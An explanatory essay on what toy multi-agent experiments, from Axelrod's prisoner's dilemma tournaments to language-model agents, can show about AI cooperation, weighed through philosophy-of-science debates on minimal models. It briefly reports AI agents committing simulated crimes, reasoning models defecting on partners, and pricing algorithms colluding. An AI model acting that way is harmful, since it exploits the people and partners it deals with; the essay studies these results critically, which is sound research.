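# What Toy Multi-Agent Environments Can and Cannot Show About AI Cooperation

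## Games, learning agents and three kinds of claim

A toy multi-agent environment is a simple artificial setting in which two or more agents interact under rules set by an experimenter. The agents may be people, small programs that learn by trial and error, or large language models like those behind chatbots. The rules may offer only a choice between two options, or they may define a small world with food, rivals and a clock. Researchers have run such experiments since 1950 to find out when self-interested parties cooperate. AI researchers adopted the method because AI systems increasingly deal with one another as well as with people, and because a toy environment can be run a thousand times at little expense.

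People often use the results to make forecasts. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4o and o1, play a two-player game. Each player either keeps 100 points or gives them to the other player, who receives double. GPT-4o gave the points away in 95 of 100 trials. The o1 model, which works through a problem at length before answering, did so in 16. After running more games of the same sort, Li and Shirado warned that over-reliance on smarter AI may erode unspoken social agreements among people. They based this warning about society on models' replies to prompts of about a hundred words. In September 2026, Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reported on language models that went on crime sprees in a simulated world. Emergence, the company that built it, thinks such a world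 is the best way to learn how AI can behave in the real one.

Some readers go to the other extreme. The AI company DeepMind described learning agents that gathered virtual apples and sometimes shot at each other with a virtual laser. Loukides (2017), in *Artificial intelligence*, then asked what we learn from this and answered "nothing at all". Neither reading can be right about every experiment. A result from a toy environment might establish any of three claims about AI systems outside it: that a behaviour can occur, that it follows under stated conditions, or that real systems tend towards it.

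### The prisoner's dilemma

Most of the experiments turn on a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do better if all cooperate. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied it at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) recounts. Without the story, two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, and neither sees the other's choice in time to react. One player's points might be these:

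| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 4 | 1 |

The conventional letters are T for temptation (4), R for reward (3), P for punishment (1) and S for the sucker's payoff (0). Any game with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma. Many authors also require 2R to exceed T + S, so that two players cannot beat steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other. This game meets that requirement, since 2R is 6 and T + S is 4.

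If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 4 points and cooperating earns 3. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defecting earns one point more in either case, so two players who care only about their own score both defect and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could go from 3 points to 4 by defecting.

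People have disagreed about what toy experiments show for about as long as the prisoner's dilemma has existed. Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play a game of this type a hundred times in a row, and the pair did not defect in every round. Flood and Dresher saw this as a counterexample to the idea that an equilibrium is a game's natural solution. John Nash, after whom the equilibrium is named, replied that a hundred linked rounds are a different game from a single round, and that the colleagues' behaviour left open whether defection is rational when people play only once.

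### Repeated play and the folk theorem

Repetition matters because a player can respond to one round's defection in the next. In theory, this stops working if both players know which round is the last. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so both defect there. They then have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and so on back to the start. Theorists therefore usually assume that the game continues after each round with a fixed probability δ, called the discount factor. δ can also represent patience, with a point next round worth δ points now. The arithmetic is the same either way.

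Take a player who cooperates until the other defects once and then defects for ever, a strategy that game theorists call Grim. Against Grim, steady cooperation earns R in every round:

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ)

Defecting now earns T once. Grim then defects for good, the best reply is to defect as well, and every later round brings P:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP / (1 − δ)

Cooperation is at least as good when the upper sum is no smaller than the lower one. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives the condition:

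δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With the payoffs above, this is (4 − 3) / (4 − 1), or 1/3. Cooperating is worth 6 and defecting 5 at δ = 1/2, but at δ = 1/5 cooperating is worth 3.75 and defecting 4.25. Defecting later does not help, because the comparison is the same in every round.

Two Grim players are therefore in equilibrium whenever δ is at least 1/3. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, whatever δ is, and there are many other equilibria between these two. According to the folk theorem, if the players are patient enough, an equilibrium exists for practically any pair of average payoffs that some mixture of the game's four outcomes can produce and that gives each player more than the 1 point a round it could secure by itself. It follows, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, that for any fraction of rounds from none to all, there is an equilibrium in which the players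 cooperate together in exactly that fraction.

So the theorem shows which outcomes players can sustain, but not which they will reach. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled experimental data from 15 papers, with 157,170 choices by 2,415 people. By their seventh repeated game, people opened with cooperation 49 per cent of the time where the payoffs and δ made cooperation sustainable, against 14 per cent where they did not. The condition clearly matters, but about half the opening moves were defections even in games where cooperation could have lasted.

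Their estimates can be applied to the game in the table, which has the same structure as one from a 1978 experiment once the payoffs are rescaled. By the fifteenth repeated game, they predict cooperation in 20 per cent of opening moves with δ at 0.105, about 50 per cent with δ at 0.5, and 81 per cent with δ at 0.895. The middle value is well above the equilibrium threshold of 1/3. For people playing their first repeated game, the predictions for the same three values are 49, 55 and 62 per cent, a much narrower spread. The threshold is the same for new and experienced players, so it does not account for the effect of experience.

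Worry about what the partner will do explains part of this. If a player thinks the partner is equally likely to play Grim or always defect, cooperating in this game is worthwhile only when δ is at least 1/2. Even in treatments that met this stricter kind of condition, Dal Bó and Fréchette found only 56 per cent cooperation in the first round of the seventh game.

When theory leaves many sustainable outcomes, people run simulations to see which ones actual learners reach. The result depends on the learners and on the other players they face. Tit for tat, a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move, became famous by winning both of Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments in the early 1980s. In a close replication about two decades later, it came fourteenth out of fifty.

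### Agents that learn and agents that read prompts

Two kinds of artificial agent fill the later experiments. Reinforcement learners find out by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, and many of them use Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the value of each action in each situation. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning*, give the rule by which the agent revises an estimate after every move:

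Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here s is the state, or situation, the agent was in, and a is the action it took. Q(s, a) is the current estimate of all the reward that will follow, with later rewards discounted. r is the reward the agent has just received, and s′ is its new state. max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate among the actions a′ available in s′. γ is the discount factor, like δ above. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one new experience shifts the old estimate.

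In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the state can be what both players did last time. That makes four states and two actions, so the agent stores only eight estimates. Suppose both players have just cooperated, the agent's estimate for defection is 20, α is 0.1 and γ is 0.9. The agent defects and earns 4, but its highest estimate in the new state, where it has just cheated its partner, is only 15. The bracket comes to 4 + 0.9 × 15 = 17.5, and the new estimate is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 17.5 = 19.75. The estimate for defection fell even though the agent earned the temptation payoff, the largest in the game. A program can learn to avoid retaliation this way without having any concept of it.

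An agent has to explore, because if it always took the action with the highest estimate, it might never discover that another was better. Under a common rule, ε-greedy, it picks an action at random with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the one with the highest estimate. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) show in *Algorithmic Collusion* that pricing programs sometimes arrive at high prices even in markets where collusion cannot be an equilibrium, and that the rate and manner of exploration help to distinguish this spurious collusion from genuine collusion.

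A second complication is that the other agents may also be learning. A single Q-learner with finitely many states and actions will converge to the correct values under certain conditions on α, but the proof assumes that the environment doesn't change. When two agents learn together, each changes the other's environment as it improves, so the proof no longer applies.

Language-model agents work quite differently. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a language model plus a "harness", ordinary code that builds the prompts, tracks the state and processes the answers. In a repeated game, the harness writes out the rules and the results of earlier rounds, the model produces text, and the harness extracts the chosen action and passes it to the game. The next prompt includes the new result. In the simplest set-ups, the model stays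 the same from round to round and only the history in the prompt changes.

Li and Shirado's prompts give the agent only the options and the points, and describe everything else, including "preferable strategies, trust level, and future interaction", as uncertain. When the researchers had groups of four play a related game for ten rounds, they did not announce in advance that it would repeat, partly because the models may have encountered the literature on repeated games in training. A Q-learner starts with only a table of numbers, whereas a language model may already have learned from what people have written about the prisoner's dilemma, which makes it harder to tell where its cooperation comes from.

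### Possibility, conditions and tendencies

Li and Shirado's experiment can support three claims that differ greatly in strength. The weakest is a possibility claim, which says that a behaviour can arise in a specified kind of system. Here the claim is that *a reasoning model can refuse to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma where a related model without reasoning training nearly always cooperates.* One well-documented case is enough to support it, provided that the model interpreted the rules correctly and the harness recorded its answers correctly. The 84 refusals by o1 are such a case, and no number of cooperative models elsewhere would disprove the claim. Philosophers have argued about how much we learn from a possibility claim, especially when it comes from a minimal model, which is not meant to resemble any real system.

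A conditional claim is a claim that a behaviour arises whenever stated conditions hold. An example is *whenever a model gets this prompt and reasons before answering, it cooperates less often than its sibling that answers at once*. A single counterexample counts against such a claim, so the evidence has to cover the whole range of the conditions. Sometimes a proof can cover that range. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) contains theorems on when Q-learners that train against themselves converge to a cooperative strategy called Pavlov, which cooperates after a round in which both players made the same move and defects otherwise. Nobody has such theorems for large language models, so researchers have to vary the conditions and observe how the models behave.

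Li and Shirado did some of this, with four pairs of models:

| Model family | Cooperation without reasoning | Cooperation with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o, o1) | 95 of 100 | 16 of 100 |
| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking) | 96 of 100 | 3 of 100 |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking) | 100 of 100 | 96 of 100 |
| DeepSeek (V3, R1) | 3 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

Cooperation falls in every row, which supports the claim as worded. The stronger claim that reasoning makes a model defect does not hold for Claude, and DeepSeek's V3 defected without reasoning. The paired models may also differ in ways other than reasoning. A cleaner test used only GPT-4o and had it write out its reasoning steps in a four-player game. Cooperation fell from 96 per cent with one step to 33 per cent with fifteen.

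All of this work used one style of prompt. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) kept the content of a player's description fixed and changed only its layout, for instance from prose to a table. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, this shifted one model's cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points, and the same change shifted another's by 1 point. A conditional claim therefore needs a separate robustness analysis for each model, in which researchers change the set-up's assumptions one after another to see whether the result holds.

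The claim that makes headlines is that AI systems that reason more will treat people, and one another, more selfishly. This is a tendency claim, meaning a claim about what real systems usually do or what pushes them. More trials of the same game cannot establish it, because the missing evidence is about the target, the real systems and situations we want to learn about from the experiment. We would need to know which models people deploy, with what instructions, how often those models face anything like a prisoner's dilemma, and whether they meet the same partners again. A deployed agent has an employer and often a record of past dealings, while the models in the experiment learned only that such things were uncertain. Direct observation of deployed systems would be the best evidence. Without it, we would need to argue that whatever lowered cooperation in the game also operates outside it,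 and that nothing there outweighs it.

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), which uses language models to study conflict and cooperation, explicitly warns against taking its results as direct evidence of how real states would behave. Li and Shirado are also cautious in places. They do not claim that current AI fundamentally lacks social intelligence, and they point out that models can choose cooperation when a prompt specifies prosocial preferences. Their models date from 2024 and early 2025, and several generations have followed, so even a sound tendency claim about those systems would need new evidence before anyone applied it to current models.

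## What a simulation establishes by showing that cooperation is possible

A single case can support a claim that something is possible, but it is less clear what we can learn from the case when each agent is three numbers in a computer's memory standing in for a person. Philosophers of science have argued about this since 2000, mostly over models from economics, and a simulation of the prisoner's dilemma has become one of their examples.

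### Neighbours, strangers and lasting partners

In *Beyond Geography*, Axelrod, Riolo and Cohen (2002) asked whether people who deal with one another over long distances can cooperate as well as neighbours do. Commentators feared that electronic communication was weakening local communities. Earlier simulations gave them some reason to worry, because cooperation did well when agents dealt only with others nearby. Cooperators then formed clusters and met fewer exploiters. Nobody knew whether cooperation would survive without these clusters.

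The simulation has 256 agents. Each agent's strategy consists of three probabilities: y is its chance of cooperating on the first move, p its chance of cooperating after the partner has cooperated, and q its chance of cooperating after the partner has defected. Written as (y, p, q), tit for tat is (1, 1, 0) and always defecting is (0, 0, 0). The payoffs are T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. At the start, the agents' values of p and q cover the whole range evenly, and y equals p.

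In each period, an agent plays four-move games with each of four partners. It then copies the strategy of its highest-scoring partner if that partner scored higher than it did. Agents misjudge this comparison one time in ten. Each of the three probabilities that define a strategy also has a one-in-ten chance of shifting randomly, which brings new strategies into the population. Axelrod and colleagues did 30 runs of 2,500 periods under each of three pairing rules.

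Under one rule, every agent gets four new random partners each period. Under another, the agents sit on a 16 by 16 grid and always play the four next to them. Under the third, each agent gets four random partners at the start and keeps them for the whole run. Fixed random partners last as long as grid neighbours do, but they don't form clusters. An agent on a large grid has 12 others exactly three steps away, while an agent in a large random network has 36, because its partners' partners rarely overlap.

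| Partners | Average score per move | Runs that reached 2.3 | Average periods to reach 2.3 | Share of later periods above 2.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New and random each period | 1.098 | 1 of 30 | 1,923 | 0.000 |
| Fixed, on a grid | 2.557 | 30 of 30 | 24 | 0.997 |
| Fixed, random | 2.575 | 30 of 30 | 26 | 0.995 |

In simulations by Axelrod and colleagues, lasting random partnerships supported cooperation as well as the grid did, but reshuffling the partners destroyed it. A population of constant defectors would average a score of 1, and a population of constant cooperators would average 3. The random starting population averages about 2.25, so the researchers counted a population as successful when its average reached 2.3. The reported averages cover the last 1,000 periods.

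An example with only two strategies, tit for tat and always defect, suggests why. Over four moves, two tit-for-tat players earn 12 points each and two defectors earn 4 each. When the two types meet, the defector gets 5 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 8 and the tit-for-tat player gets 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. If each player plays one game with each of its four partners, a lone tit-for-tat player among defectors earns 12, while each of its partners earns 8 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 20, so nobody copies it. But if two tit-for-tat players are partners and everyone else defects, each of the two earns 12 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 21. Their defecting partners still earn 20, so they switch to tit for tat.

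When partnerships last, every agent that has switched to tit for tat keeps at least one partner who also plays it, so the group grows. If partners change, these agents are scattered among defectors and lose. With random mixing, tit for tat earns more than defection on average only if over a fifth of the population already plays it. The simulated strategies are noisier than these two, but the results are consistent with this account. Cooperation fell at first under all three rules, because defectors did best against the random starting mix. With lasting partners it recovered, and the population settled near tit for tat. A companion study, *The Role of Social Structure in the Maintenance of Cooperative Regimes* (Cohen, Riolo and Axelrod, 2001), called this effect a "shadow of the adaptive future".

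The design helps cooperation in an easily overlooked way, because the agents can't count moves. Axelrod and colleagues chose four-move games to make cooperation hard, and in theory it should fail completely when players know which move is last. But these agents' strategies respond only to the partner's previous move, so they can't tell when the last move has come or reason back from it. A person could do both, and so could a language model that had read the rules.

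Inside the simulation, it is well supported that, given these payoffs and this way of learning, cooperation lasts if partnerships do. Axelrod and colleagues went further. They wrote that earlier research was consistent with cooperation among far-flung people but that direct evidence was missing, and they intended their simulations to provide it. They concluded that social capital, meaning networks of trust and reciprocity, can flourish online to the extent that online networks are stable.

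### Credible worlds

In 2021 the philosophers Till Grüne-Yanoff and Philippe Verreault-Julien used this simulation as a case in an article on how-possibly explanations in economics. A how-possibly explanation is an account of how something could come about, without the claim that it did so. William Dray introduced the term in 1957 for explanations of events that people had thought impossible, and later writers use it for any account of a phenomenon's possible causes. Economists' agent-based models, like this simulation, consist of many simple agents interacting. In *Simulare per spiegare*, Priori (2025) argues that these models give how-possibly explanations by reconstructing a plausible mechanism.

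The economist Robert Sugden thinks modellers can often claim more. *Not-so-minimal Models* (Casini, 2014) describes Sugden's main example, Thomas Schelling's model of housing segregation. Schelling placed pennies and dimes on a grid to represent two racial groups. To model a preference for neighbours of one's own group, he moved a coin to a free square if less than a certain share of its neighbours were of its own kind. The coins ended up segregated from many starting arrangements and with various strengths of preference, though no one planned it.

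In Sugden's view, each run of Schelling's model describes a city that could be real. The city is credible in the way a good story is, because its parts are consistent with each other and with what we know about causes. Segregation occurs in many real cities and in many of Schelling's imaginary ones, so Sugden infers that what causes it in the imaginary cities probably also causes it in the real ones. He treats this as ordinary induction, with the imaginary cities counting as further instances.

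The 256 agents make a fairly credible community because, like people, they copy those who prosper, misjudge who is prospering, and remember who cheated them. But real people can also leave a bad partner or warn others about one, which the agents cannot do. Sugden's induction also requires the effect to occur in both the simulation and the real world. Schelling could point to segregated cities, but Axelrod and colleagues reported no online community in which cooperation rose or fell with the permanence of its links. Without such cases, Sugden's reasoning gives us little more than a hypothesis worth testing.

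### Learning from a model that resembles nothing

Grüne-Yanoff argued in 2009 that models like Schelling's can't support conclusions about what happens in real cities. Schelling called his coins neighbours and gave them preferences, but he didn't justify the details by comparing them with any real neighbourhood. Grüne-Yanoff calls such models minimal, meaning that they have no similarity to the world, obey no natural laws and don't isolate any real factor the way a laboratory experiment isolates one cause by holding the others fixed.

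He still thinks we can learn from them, by which he means that studying a model can justifiably change our confidence in a hypothesis about the world. A credible model presents a possibility that we should take seriously, and one such possibility can undermine a belief that something is impossible or necessary. Someone who thought that segregation requires racism should be less sure after seeing Schelling's coins, though they have not learned why any actual city is segregated.

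Axelrod and colleagues' simulation fits Grüne-Yanoff's account better than Sugden's. It challenges the belief that self-interested agents need clustered neighbourhoods to cooperate. People had reason to believe this, because clustering was the standard explanation of why local interaction helps. Axelrod and colleagues themselves called their result surprising. A simulation that only confirmed that neighbours can cooperate would have taught us nothing in Grüne-Yanoff's sense, because nobody doubted that they can.

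The 30 successful runs with fixed random partners refute the belief that every conceivable agent needs clustered neighbourhoods to cooperate. But the commentators who worried about the internet believed this about people, with their actual psychology, and it is hard to see how agents with no resemblance to people could count against that.

Roberto Fumagalli has made this objection for a decade. In *No Learning from Minimal Models* (2015), he complained that defenders of minimal models never explain which of a model's features we are supposed to learn from. He argued that we can't learn anything about a real target from a minimal model unless we add information or assumptions about that target. If we do add them, we can fairly ask how much of what we learned came from the model.

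Fumagalli (2016), in *Why We Cannot Learn from Minimal Models*, developed the point into something like a dilemma. Almost any model has some similarity to almost any target, so if "minimal" strictly means having no similarity, perhaps no model qualifies, and the thesis that we learn from minimal models is empty. Defenders sometimes hint at a looser meaning, on which a model also counts as minimal if nobody has yet worked out how it resembles its target. Fumagalli replies that the thesis then becomes trivial, since such a model may still resemble its target. He also argues that, under Grüne-Yanoff's own definition of learning, someone who merely gets the idea for a hypothesis from a model has learned nothing from it.

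One reason to apply the simulation of distant partners to people is that they may well also copy successful partners and answer defection with defection. The evidence for that has to come from studies of people. The simulation shows what follows if it is true. This is useful, because few readers could have guessed that clusters would make no difference, but it is less than the direct evidence that Axelrod and colleagues set out to provide.

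### Possible for all we know, and possible in fact

Grüne-Yanoff and his co-authors have since replied that the dispute mixes two kinds of possibility. Something is epistemically possible if nothing we know rules it out. It is objectively possible if it could really happen, given the laws and causes involved. Someone who finds an old key may not know whether it opens the cellar, so it is epistemically possible for them that it does. Whether it *can* open the cellar depends on the shape of the metal, whatever they know. Something can also be objectively possible without being epistemically possible, as when we know that a glass didn't break yesterday but could have.

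As a conclusion from the simulation, "people can cooperate through lasting links without clusters" could mean that nothing we know rules this out. That was already true before anyone ran the program, as Axelrod and colleagues acknowledged when they called earlier research consistent with it. It could also mean that real people would be able to sustain cooperation in such a network, which is a more useful claim but much harder to support.

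A working program proves that its assumptions and its outcome don't contradict each other, so the outcome is logically possible. We learn little from this, because almost everything is logically possible. One could write a program in ten minutes in which every agent always cooperates, whoever its partners are. It would show that cooperation without lasting links is logically possible, but it would give no one a reason to be more hopeful about the internet. The 2002 simulation is more interesting because its agents can defect, profit from defecting, and learn. Those features matter because people have them too, so our interest in the simulation already depends on its agents resembling people.

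Sjölin Wirling and Grüne-Yanoff argued in 2022 that, once we separate the two notions, minimal models can justify claims of objective possibility about real targets, and that those who deny this are mistaken or talking about something else. Fumagalli disagrees in the more recent *Minimal Models, Minimal Results*, arguing that a minimal model can't justify such a claim by itself. He defends this against several replies, including that logical possibility is enough and that a model may have a hypothetical or fictional target. But he grants that highly idealised models, which leave out or distort real causes, may give valuable knowledge of what is possible, and he recommends giving up the strictest definitions of a minimal model.

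In *Extending Similarity-Based Epistemology of Modality with Models*, Sjölin Wirling also proposes a positive account that seems compatible with much of what Fumagalli wants. We know that a cup can break because cups like it have broken. She suggests that scientists build models as counterparts that are similar to the target in the relevant respects, so what happens in the model is evidence of what could happen in the target. Similarity is then the reason for inferring an objective possibility from a model, and strictly minimal models lack it by definition. For the 256 agents, the inference would be as good as the evidence that people learn from their partners in roughly the way the agents do.

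### Two artificial stock markets

Casini agrees with Sugden that some minimal models explain real events. His examples are two artificial stock markets. In real markets, price changes tend to follow others of similar size, and extreme changes are more common than they would be under a bell curve. Textbook theory, in which all traders are equally rational and prices move only on news, doesn't account for either pattern.

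In the model by Thomas Lux and Michele Marchesi, some traders buy when the price is below an asset's underlying value and sell when it is above. The others, called chartists, follow the trend and the mood of the crowd. Traders switch groups according to which does better. The news reaching this market is equally random throughout, yet prices alternate between calm and turbulence, which breaks out when the share of chartists passes a critical level. In the second model, by Brian Arthur and colleagues, each trader carries 100 forecasting rules and occasionally replaces the worst with new combinations. Prices behave as the textbook predicts when traders revise their rules slowly, but show realistic turbulence when they revise them quickly.

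Casini concludes that differences among traders explain the turbulence in real markets. He considers the two models credible as wholes, although neither isolates a real factor and both contain obvious fictions, because their psychological assumptions are more plausible than the textbook's, their results hold when starting conditions and parameters change, and two quite different mechanisms lead to the same pattern. He thinks Schelling's model is not varied enough to support this kind of explanation, and suspects that Grüne-Yanoff generalised from a weak example.

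Fumagalli replies that Casini has changed the subject, because Casini counts models as minimal even when they bear some similarity to their targets. He is right, since Casini says openly that hardly any economic model is minimal in the literal sense, and that his markets and Schelling's city bear weak similarities to real ones. The two therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Both think we need some link to the target, and Casini describes what a loose link might look like.

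Casini's positive argument has a gap, though. Two models in which traders differ show two ways in which differences could produce turbulence, but they don't rule out other causes. The second model's result also depends on the speed of learning. Casini admits that this speed has no clear meaning in real markets, which makes it difficult to use as an explanation of a crash.

The simulation of distant partners falls short of Casini's standard in a more basic way, because he begins with price records that need explaining and Axelrod and colleagues had no comparable records of cooperation online. They did try several pairing rules besides the three in the table, but every agent in the main comparison learned by copying its best partner. On Casini's terms, we would want to see the same result with agents that learn in some other way.

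### Explaining by showing that details do not matter

*Minimal Model Explanations* (Batterman and Rice, 2014) uses the word "minimal" in a different sense. It argues that a simple model explains a pattern found across very different systems when we can show why the details that distinguish those systems are irrelevant to the pattern. The model and the real systems then belong to one universality class, a term from physics for a group of systems that behave alike on a large scale even though their small parts differ. Batterman and Rice reject what most philosophers assume, that a model explains a real system because the two share certain features, such as a common cause.

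One of their examples is Ronald Fisher's account of why so many species have about as many males as females. If males are scarce, the average male has more offspring than the average female, so parents who produce more sons have more grandchildren. The advantage disappears as the numbers even out, and it reverses if males outnumber females. The argument applies to animals that otherwise have very little in common, so a crude model of it can leave out their physical details.

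Marc Lange raised three objections to Batterman and Rice's account in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"* (2015). First, a simple model is supposed to help explain real systems, but real systems don't explain the model. If belonging to the same class were all that mattered, real systems should explain the model too. Second, belonging to that class looks like a feature that the model and the real systems share, so the account may amount to the view that Batterman and Rice reject. Third, Lange finds their reasons for rejecting that view unpersuasive.

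*Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* defends Batterman and Rice. It traces the complaints about direction and about their reasons to a misunderstanding of what they want to explain, and it denies that their account collapses. The first part of this reply has some merit, because Batterman and Rice want to know why many different systems share a pattern, and explaining that need not mean explaining one system by another. The worry about collapse matters less for anyone judging an experiment. Whether or not we call membership of the class a shared feature, someone still has to do the difficult work of showing that the omitted details make no difference.

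Axelrod and colleagues reported scores of 2.557 and 2.575, which are good evidence that clustering is irrelevant to cooperation among these agents as long as their links last. They gave no argument that the other differences between a person and an agent defined by three probabilities are irrelevant. Memory, gossip and the freedom to walk away could all plausibly matter.

### When the program is the real thing

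Suppose an experimenter repeats the 2002 design with 256 copies of a language-model agent, and the copies cooperate when partnerships last and defect when partners change. For this result to be informative, Sugden's account would require a set-up that a company might plausibly deploy and signs of the same pattern among agents already in use. Grüne-Yanoff's account would require the result to undermine a well-founded belief that someone holds. Mass defection by GPT-4o might do this, but cooperation between strangers would not, because GPT-4o was already generous in Li and Shirado's game without any promise of a lasting partner.

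Casini would want the experimenter to repeat the result with other prompts, other payoffs and agents built on different principles. Batterman and Rice would go further and require the experimenter to show why the differences between such agents don't affect the outcome. That looks infeasible for any model as sensitive to its prompt's layout as the one Ye and colleagues tested.

Fumagalli would ask what connects the 256 copies with whatever the conclusion is about. That question is easier to answer now than it was in 2002. Axelrod and colleagues' agents stood for people, whereas a copy of GPT-4o in an experiment is GPT-4o itself. If the conclusion is that this model can defect on a partner in this game, a single defection proves it, because whatever happens is objectively possible. No one has to argue that the agent resembles the target. The same holds for Q-learners. Their learning rate is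 a working part of the program, unlike the learning speed in the artificial stock market, which corresponds to nothing anyone can identify.

By this reasoning, even the 2002 simulation is an experiment on programs that imitate. If a firm released trading programs that copied their most successful partner, the 30 runs with fixed random partners would be a trial of very similar software. The same runs can be a highly idealised model of human society or a direct test of imitating programs, depending on what we want to draw conclusions about.

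Fumagalli's objection applies again to most of the conclusions that people care about. The agent in the experiment may be real, but its surroundings are a model of something else. A hundred points in a prompt stand for money or effort, and a fixed list of partners stands for a business relationship. We can infer how GPT-4o would handle a client's money from how it handles points only if the two situations are alike in whatever determines its choice. Showing that they are alike requires evidence from outside the game, as does any conclusion about a later model, which is a different system with different training. Li and Shirado's warning about human society needs still more evidence, since their games had no people in them.

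It is also easy to show that a behaviour is possible in real programs. Experimenters can get a language model to do nearly anything by telling it to, and a Q-learner will pursue whatever reward they choose. A model that defects when its prompt tells it to shows that defection is possible, but the result is of no interest. A possibility result deserves attention when nobody built the behaviour in and the conditions could plausibly arise outside the laboratory.

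Showing that cooperation is possible in a simulation is most useful for refuting a guarantee that it can't happen. Suppose a developer claims that pricing programs of a certain kind can't keep prices high unless someone instructs them to. One pair of such programs that keeps prices high without instruction refutes the claim, and the researcher doesn't need to show that the toy market resembles a real one. If the developer then narrows the claim to real markets, the resemblance does matter, but the developer also has to produce evidence about it.

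## When agreement among different models counts as evidence

One working case is enough to show that something is possible. To support stronger claims, researchers often use robustness analysis, which treats agreement between altered versions of a model as evidence. The claim that tit for tat is the best way to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma is a good test of this practice, because people have re-run and re-analysed the experiment behind it for decades.

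### Two tournaments with the same winner

In 1979 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited 14 researchers who had studied the prisoner's dilemma to submit programs that would play it. Each program played 200 moves against every other program, against a copy of itself, and against RANDOM, which in effect tossed a coin. The payoffs were T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, so two programs that always cooperated would earn 600 points each and two that always defected would earn 200. The program with the most points over all matches won. The winner was tit for tat, the simplest entry, submitted by Anatol Rapoport. It averaged 504 points a match, against 500 for the runner-up, a program by Nicolaus Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi.

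Axelrod sent an analysis of these results to the entrants in a second tournament, which was open to the public as well as academics and had 63 programs, counting RANDOM. Players no longer knew when a match would end. Axelrod had drawn five match lengths at random beforehand, averaging 151 moves, and every pair of programs played all five. Rapoport entered tit for tat again, and it won again.

Axelrod attributed tit for tat's success to a few general properties: it never defects first, retaliates at once, forgives as soon as the other player cooperates, isn't designed to outscore its partner, and is simple enough for others to understand. He meant this as advice for people, and many social scientists repeated it for decades.

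### Running the tournaments again

The code for the first tournament is lost, but the Fortran programs from the second survive. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got them working and repeated the tournament 25,000 times, since some of the programs make random choices. Tit for tat won 63 per cent of the repeats. Otto Borufsen's program, which originally came third, won 31 per cent. It plays much like tit for tat but can break out of a cycle of retaliation. Axelrod ran his tournament only once, so with different random numbers he might well have announced a different winner.

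Knight and colleagues then changed the tournament itself. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, had already done something similar with the published scores of the first one. (This is Amnon Rapoport, not the Anatol Rapoport who entered tit for tat.)

| Tournament | Change | Result for tit for tat |
|---|---|---|
| Second | One extra program from a modern collection | Won 85% of tournaments |
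| Second | Four extra programs | Won 75% of tournaments |
| Second | Each move has a 1% chance of flipping by accident | Below 10th of 63 |
| Second | 209 extra programs | Below 16th of 272 |
| First | Three groups of five, then a final for the group winners | Won 11% of tournaments |
| First | Ranking by matches won instead of points | Last of 15 |

A few extra programs make little difference because the original ones still make up at least 94 per cent of the field. Those programs suit tit for tat because their authors knew that it had won, and many wrote programs that resembled it or cooperated well with it. Programs in the reproduced tournament cooperated on 75 per cent of their moves.

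Accidental defections hurt tit for tat because it copies them. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, they take turns defecting until another accident, and each averages 2.5 points a move instead of 3. The next accident may restore cooperation or leave both of them defecting.

In the field of 272, eleven of the top sixteen programs had learned their strategies through automated training instead of having them written by a person. They cooperated with one another and also exploited weaker programs, which tit for tat can't do. An earlier study, *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2017), repeated a tournament of 176 strategies 50,000 times, and tit for tat never won. Knight and colleagues found that the new winners still tend to avoid defecting first and to reciprocate both cooperation and defection. But being a little envious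 helped and being clever did no harm, so Axelrod's advice to be simple and free of envy has held up less well.

The re-analysis of the first tournament needs more careful reading. Tit for tat did badly in the two-stage version partly because everyone knew that the match would end after move 200. Against tit for tat, the Tideman and Chieruzzi program scored 600 to 595, which is what a program gets by defecting on the last two moves:

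198 × 3 + 5 + 1 = 600

198 × 3 + 0 + 1 = 595

Together, two programs with this pattern of scores won 55 per cent of the two-stage tournaments, sometimes by a single point. Axelrod had removed the known ending from his second tournament, so this result matters little for the general claim. Ranking by matches won isn't a fair test either, because tit for tat can never outscore its partner and the entrants' goal under the rules was to collect points.

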